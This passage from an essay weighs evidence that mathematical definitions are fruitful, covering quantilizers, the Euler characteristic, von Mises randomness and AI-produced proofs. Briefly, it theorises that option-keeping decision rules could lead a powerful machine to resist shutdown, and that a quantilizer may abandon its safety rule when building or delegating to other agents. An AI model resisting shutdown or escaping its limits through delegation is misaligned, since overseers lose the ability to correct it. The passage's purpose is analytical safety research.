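But consensus sampling has no score, so it is not a rediscovery of the quantilizer. The two share a limit on how far any probability may grow, which also appeared in finance. The evidence that this limit is natural is therefore better than the evidence for the quantilizer, which adds a score to the limit.

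### Use in theorems

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) includes quantilizers in a theorem about which outcomes decision rules tend to choose. One of its examples is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three endings: death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different scores to these endings. A maximizer survives in four of the six, and so does a program that always picks the lowest score, because Pac-Man survives in two of the three endings.

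A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and q = ⅔ chooses at random between the two best endings. It always survives in the two cases where death scores lowest, and survives half the time in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. This is reassuring in harmless games, but the same reasoning suggests that many decision rules tend to keep options open, which could lead a powerful machine to resist being switched off.

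People outside MIRI used the definition in this theorem, but only as an example. Quantilizers are one of the seven rules listed, along with a version of best-of-n. A more general theorem in the same paper covers every rule whose choices depend only on expected scores, so the definition isn't needed to prove the result.

The uniform base distribution gives every outcome on the list the same probability, so the probability of an event depends on how we divide outcomes up. If we listed ten ways of dying instead of one, death would become more likely. A base distribution copied from human behaviour does not have this problem, because splitting an action into ten variants divides its probability among them.

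Other uses are more limited. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) cites Taylor's paper but, as its title indicates, replaces maximisation with targets that a program should meet on average. Carey called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far, but found that it had received little attention, perhaps because researchers were unsure what problem it solves.

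### Many choices in a row

MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, each with a base probability of 0.1 when its turn comes, so the whole plan has a base probability of one in a million. If the harmful step always has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it every time, and the harm becomes certain. Over T separate choices, the factor of 1/q can grow to (1/q)^T.

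The factor is so large because the selection is that strong. A six-step plan in which every step is among the best tenth is one in a million, even though no single choice looks extreme. If the costs of the choices add up, and earlier choices affect neither later costs nor later base distributions, the total expected cost is still at most 1/q times that of the base, so the danger comes from harms that need several steps.

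We could instead quantilize once, over complete plans. With q = 0.1, the harmful plan would have a probability of at most one in 100,000. But the machine would have to compare whole plans, including how it would respond to events, and it would gain less than by selecting at every step.

For a long process, we could also limit how often the machine visits each state, relative to how often a trusted way of acting would visit it. If costs depend only on the current state, the same proof bounds their average. But the recipe no longer works, because the machine can't spend all its time in the best fraction of states if it has to cross a low-scoring corridor to reach a high-scoring room. The optimisation problem still makes sense, and standard linear programming can solve it if there are finitely many states.

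The two descriptions of a quantilizer therefore stop being equivalent here, just as the two definitions of "prime" do outside the ordinary whole numbers. Only the description as an optimisation problem carries over, so it seems to be the better definition, although the recipe is easier to remember and gave the quantilizer its name.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* uses a threshold instead of the fraction q, and leaves open when a program could adjust this threshold on its own as it learns.

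### Choosing the base and the fraction

The bound only compares the quantilizer with its base distribution, so it gives little assurance if the base is dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, until the quantilizer fails, possibly without warning.

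An invented example shows how much depends on knowing the hidden cost. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of k. The quantilizer's expected score is 1 − q/2 and its expected cost is at most k/q, so its expected true value is at least 1 − q/2 − k/q.

| Hidden cost k | q = 1 (imitation) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
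| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −4.005 |

When k is 0.005, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees far more than imitation. When k is ten times larger, the same choice is no better than imitation, and q = 0.01 could be disastrous. The theorem doesn't help us find k, because it assumes the cost is hidden.

*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep to its rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI is more hopeful in its announcement, arguing that a quantilizer will rarely hand decisions over to a maximizer if the base distribution gives doing so a low probability. Both can be right, because the bound limits the chance of a single dangerous act of delegation but doesn't make the quantilizer value the bound.

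In a comment in its newsletter, Forethought lists how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. Best-of-n is a partial answer if we have a model that imitates people well. But a learned imitation may give some harmful action a much higher probability than people do, and the guarantee then applies to the imitation rather than to people.

### What experiments can test

Experiments can show whether a trained program stays close to its base distribution, and how strongly one can select on a particular score before real performance falls. Carey's three tasks and the curves of Yu and colleagues do this. Such results can't contradict the cost bound, but they could show that the bound rarely matters in practice or that its assumptions rarely hold.

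The harms the bound is meant for are the hardest to measure. If 1,000 independent samples from the base distribution are all harmless, we can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 are harmful. With q = 0.01, the bound then allows a harm rate of up to 30 per cent. To bring this down to 1 per cent, we would need about 30,000 harmless samples in a row and some way to recognise harm.

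## When do these tests mislead?

Reflective oracles and quantilizers date from 2015 and logical inductors from 2016. None of the three has spread far beyond the people who first worked on it, but ten years is a short time to judge a mathematical definition.

### Late successes

In 1758 Euler conjectured that corners minus edges plus faces is 2 for every polyhedron, but there are exceptions such as the picture frame and the hollow cube. Poincaré accounted for them in 1895 by proving that the count is 2 − 2g if the solid's surface is in one piece and has g holes through it. A cube therefore gives 2 and a picture frame gives 0. The hollow cube gives 4 because its surface has two separate pieces that contribute 2 each.

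Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) retell this history in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*. Mathematicians now call the count the Euler characteristic, and people also use it in physics and data science. Someone judging it in 1800 would have seen a formula that held for solids, with some exceptions, and would have had no reason to think the exceptions were the informative part.

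A hostile response to a definition can mislead as much as silence about it. In 1888 Dedekind defined the whole numbers as any system that starts from one element and generates the rest freely with a successor function. He proved that all such systems have the same structure. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) calls this work "ahead of its time". Dedekind preferred axioms and sets to explicit formulas and calculation, and other mathematicians resisted this style for decades. As late as 1964, the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel compared the author of a textbook in the abstract style to "a pig broken into a beautiful garden". By Siegel's own account, the style had already taken over a large part of algebra.

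If nobody outside the inventors' circle uses a definition within ten years, how much that counts against it depends partly on how quickly good definitions find users. As an invented example, suppose a definition has an even chance of being good, and that half of good definitions but only one in twenty bad ones find an outside user within ten years. Going ten years without one then lowers the probability that the definition is good from 0.5 to about 0.34. If only a fifth of good definitions find a user that quickly, the probability falls to about 0.46. We don't know the true proportions.

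How long to wait for a definition to prove fruitful depends partly on why people haven't used it. Waiting longer probably won't help if people who had the problem tried the definition and dropped it, but if they never heard of it, the fact that they don't use it shows very little. Mercier and colleagues, who want something much like a logical inductor but don't cite it, may not have come across it.

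### Small communities

Ten papers by a definition's inventors may show less than one by a stranger, but a plain count of citations hides the difference. A better count might go like this:

1. Leave out works that only explain the definition or list it as an example. Keep those whose proofs or programs would have to change without it.
2. Sort the rest by their authors: the inventors and their colleagues, people who have written a paper with an inventor, and strangers.
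3. Count teams instead of papers, so that five papers by one team count once.
4. Mark the works that solve a problem someone posed before the definition existed.

The first rule excludes *Math for AI safety*, which explains logical inductors but proves nothing with them. It also excludes the theorem about power-seeking that includes quantilizers among its examples. The theory of mutually predicting agents from a mostly Google-based team passes, because one version of it relies on reflective oracles. But Hutter, one of its thirteen authors, has also written with Taylor, so under the second rule the paper doesn't count as work by strangers. It seems too strict to exclude a paper because of one author in thirteen. Anyone who counts this way should publish the list of works along with the totals.

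A small field may contain no strangers who need the definition, so a low count is weak evidence about its quality. Under the fourth rule, however, even an inventor's own work is good evidence if it solves an old problem. Bessis (2026) gives an example in *The fall of the theorem economy*. In 2006 he wrote a paper on Garside theory, a specialised part of algebra, in which he replaced the usual axioms with slightly more general ones. He left research before tidying it up and never submitted it to a journal. But he used one of its definitions to prove a classical conjecture in his area. Other people later used his definitions in a 700-page book, and dozens of papers have cited his paper.

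### Definitions that failed

Uniform convergence, Riemann surfaces and the Legendre symbol all succeeded, which is why people write about them. If many forgotten definitions also unified several cases and looked natural to their inventors, passing those tests is weaker evidence of progress than the histories suggest.

Forgotten definitions are hard to find. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) sort unsuccessful mathematics into six kinds. One is the "developmental dead end", a concept or direction that yields little progress within some period, but their list gives no example of one.

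Refuted definitions are easier to find. In 1919, Richard von Mises proposed a definition of a random sequence of coin tosses. Heads must come up half the time in the long run, both in the whole sequence and in any part of it that a gambler could pick out by a rule based on earlier tosses. This captures the idea that no system beats a fair coin. But in 1939 Jean Ville proved that, for any countable list of such rules, some sequence meets the definition for every rule on the list even though heads never fall behind tails. With a fair coin, the lead changes infinitely often with probability 1.

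Von Mises's definition of randomness looked natural but turned out to be wrong. It was still useful, because Ville replaced its selection rules with betting strategies, which later mathematicians used to define randomness successfully. We know about the failure only because Ville proved a theorem about it. When people simply stop using a definition, no such theorem records the failure, so it is easier to forget.

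We could avoid this bias by choosing definitions without regard to whether they succeeded. Researchers could take every new definition in one journal from 1960, ask mathematicians to score each for unification and explanation, and then check which ones people still used in 1990. A language model could do much of the searching, as in D'Alessandro's study of 5,000 papers. Finding fair judges would be harder, because any specialist would recognise the definitions that succeeded.

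### Natural or only familiar?

Students meet the definition of a group early and use it in course after course. By the time they can judge whether it is natural, they can hardly imagine algebra without it. They also use it in their own papers, which raises the count of later uses.

Hadari and Koberda propose an experiment that might separate the two explanations. They would have many communities of AI systems, isolated from one another, develop mathematics on their own, and would vary the communities' starting vocabulary, rules of reasoning and memory. A concept that recurred under very different conditions would be a "conceptual attractor", while one that appeared only under particular conditions would look like an accident of history. A small first version would give a few communities the same problems about finite graphs.

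Recurrence could still mislead if all the systems had learned from the same texts. Telling a trained model to ignore what it learned isn't enough, so Hadari and Koberda suggest training models only on mathematics from before a chosen date. Someone would also have to decide whether two communities had found the same concept but described it in different words. Failure to find a translation would not prove that the concepts were different.

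They also suggest comparing similar communities with and without a given concept, which seems the better test of circularity. If we gave a definition to a random half of the communities and withheld it from the rest, any difference in what the two groups could prove would come from the definition and not from its reputation.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment on a laptop. Their system received data about triangulated spheres and doughnut-shaped surfaces, together with some linear algebra but no topology. One program proposed formulas that fitted the data. Another changed how much weight each surface received. The system earned a reward for formulas that an automated prover could prove.

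The researchers looked for the Euler characteristic and the first Betti number in the formulas. The first Betti number counts the independent loops on a surface that don't enclose a region of it. It is 0 for a sphere and 2 for a doughnut. Betti numbers belong to homology, the algebraic theory of holes that grew out of work on Euler's conjecture.

| Version of the system | Formulas with the Euler characteristic | Formulas with the first Betti number |
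|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| No reward for provable formulas | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Fixed weights for the surfaces | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Formula-fitting alone | 0% | 0% |

Rewarding the system for proofs made almost no difference for the Euler characteristic, which Euler had found as a pattern in examples, but a clear difference for the Betti number, which mathematicians developed while trying to prove things about that pattern. Nobody had taught the system topology, so this is some evidence that the Betti number owes its place in mathematics to more than teaching.

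But the researchers chose to describe each surface to the system by the sizes and ranks of certain matrices, and the Betti number is a simple difference between two such quantities. They also told the system that two related Betti numbers equal 1. In another run, without those two facts and with surfaces in several pieces added, the system still found a formula linking the Euler characteristic to the Betti numbers. The experiment shows that someone who starts from those matrices can arrive at homology, but it doesn't show that everyone would start from them.

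### Ergodic theory and physics

A definition can be fruitful in mathematics and still not meet the need that prompted it. Ludwig Boltzmann needed the long-run average of a quantity to explain how gases behave. He assumed that this equals the quantity's average over all the states the gas could be in, but gave no acceptable argument for it. In the early 1930s von Neumann and George Birkhoff found that ergodicity guarantees the equality for almost all starting states.

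A clock hand meets the condition if it moves by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. It then spends a quarter of its time in each quarter of the dial, so the average over time matches the average over positions. If it moves half a turn at each step instead, it fails the condition because it visits only two positions, and the averages can differ.

The definition of ergodicity was exactly what the argument about gases needed, and it led to a rich theory. But according to Werndl, ergodic theory affected statistical mechanics less than people had expected, partly because physicists doubted whether the relevant systems are ergodic, which was hard to prove. Ergodic theory instead developed its own research problems and considerably influenced probability theory and the study of chaos. The definition was fruitful and the theorems were correct, but this did not show that a gas is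 ergodic.

Definitions meant to describe real agents face the same difficulty. Suppose we prove that every agent of a certain kind behaves well. To apply the theorem to an actual machine, we need a way to tell whether the machine is of that kind, or close enough for the conclusion to hold roughly. The four tests don't check whether a definition gives us one. *Math for AI safety* asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" that researchers can use to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, if it has any. The survey treats defining the desired behaviour as the first of five stages, followed by measuring, training, testing and deployment. A failure at a later stage may show that the definition was wrong. For example, a tool for proving inequalities might return a correct proof of a weaker statement than its user wanted. Researchers can't correct a definition of an ideal agent in this way if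 they can't compare that agent with a real one.

### When proofs are cheap

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe the release in *On mass-produced math*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

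Carnap's idea of counting theorems was flawed in principle, because every definition has endless trivial consequences. It worked tolerably in practice because mathematicians published theorems they had thought worth weeks or months of effort. At the prices above, the inventor of a definition could now buy a hundred theorems about it for $100,000 or less, so the count has to be limited to theorems that someone wanted before the definition appeared.

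Citations also need care, because an author can cite its own work. The best-known result in the release rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in the release cite it, and they link to one follow-up elsewhere. We treat the four papers as the author's use of its own work, so only the follow-up would count as use by others.

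Machine proofs can also make a definition look less useful than it is. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The AI proofs tended to build long chains from basic tools, where people would cite a later, more established result. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) suggests that such differences arise because people are weak at computation and so rely heavily on concepts. A model that can carry out a long calculation may skip a definition that people would find indispensable.

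When a model does use a definition, the evidence that the definition is fruitful may be stronger. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite construction, taken from ergodic theory, that replaces a smooth space with an object of a different kind. Sauer and Sabine Braun used it in a paper on curvature, and it later appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be. Flattery of Sauer would not explain its use there, so this is good evidence that the construction is fruitful.

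Mathematicians disagree about whether OpenAI's October 6 release was progress. In the *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics and called for a science centred on human understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in these papers once they understood them. Aaronson is predicting later use, which we can eventually check.

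The test of explanation is less affected when proofs become easy to produce. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and released about seventeen million lines of Lean code. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified that the code proves the standard statement. Hadari and Koberda observe that explaining why the argument works, and which of its ideas matter, is a further task. A definition that turned the seventeen million lines into a proof people could follow would be a great advance, even though it would add no new theorems.

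### Definitions made by machines

AI systems have so far been much better at proving theorems than at introducing definitions that other people use. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote at the end of November 2026 that no AI had independently produced a new concept as clear and significant as homology or groups. Hadari and Koberda find that most of OpenAI's visible output added accepted results without comparably changing the vocabulary mathematicians use or the questions they ask.

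Two papers give smaller examples. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) relies on a definition, the "suffix-parallel baseline", that came out of its authors' conversations with AI models. So far, only the people who introduced this definition have used it. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system that makes its own definitions and learns which ones to pursue. The system did better than fixed rules at discovering concepts in elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields.

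It is too early to conclude much from the lack of a famous example. OpenAI gave its model existing problems to solve, which is a poor test of whether it can invent concepts, and a few months is little time for a definition to spread.

As proofs become easier to produce, what mathematicians get credit for may also change. Bessis complains that, by the unwritten rules of the profession, definitions are "worth zero points". In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes discounting whatever standard AI tools could reproduce in a paper, but would still credit the creation of concepts, among other things. This would encourage mathematicians to work on definitions, but it would also give them a reason to introduce unneeded ones and to cite their own.

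### Can a trained model rediscover anything?

A model trained on the mathematical literature has probably read most of the definitions it might rediscover. Aggarwal and colleagues gave several commercial models their data on spheres and doughnuts and asked for an interesting formula. All of the models had learned about homology in training. Without an explicit hint, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 of 60 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in none. With a strong hint, Fable recognised it in all 10 runs, and Astra in 1 of 10.

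The successes were not rediscoveries, since in one of them Fable used the textbook names and symbols. The failures show that a model may know a concept well and still not apply it where it fits. So when a model does choose a definition it has read about, that is some evidence of how useful the definition is for the problem, though not of independent rediscovery.

Keeping a source out of the prompt does little to show that a model reached a result independently. *Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function* (2026) reports on two sessions with a model. In one, the prompt included part of an earlier AI-written preprint. In the other, the model proved a bound of the same order without the preprint, using a different argument, though with a constant about 45 times smaller. So the model could make this kind of improvement without the preprint in its prompt, but its training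 data may have included the main ideas.

A convincing rediscovery of the logical inductor would need a model trained only on texts from before 2016. A hundred runs of that model would count as one rediscovery at most, because they would share the same training. Several models built by different teams would be better, but they would not be fully independent if they were trained on the same texts. They would all have been trained on the work of Ramsey, de Finetti and Dawid on betting and calibration. This would not disqualify them, since Garrabrant and colleagues also built on earlier work about betting, and a human rediscoverer probably would too.
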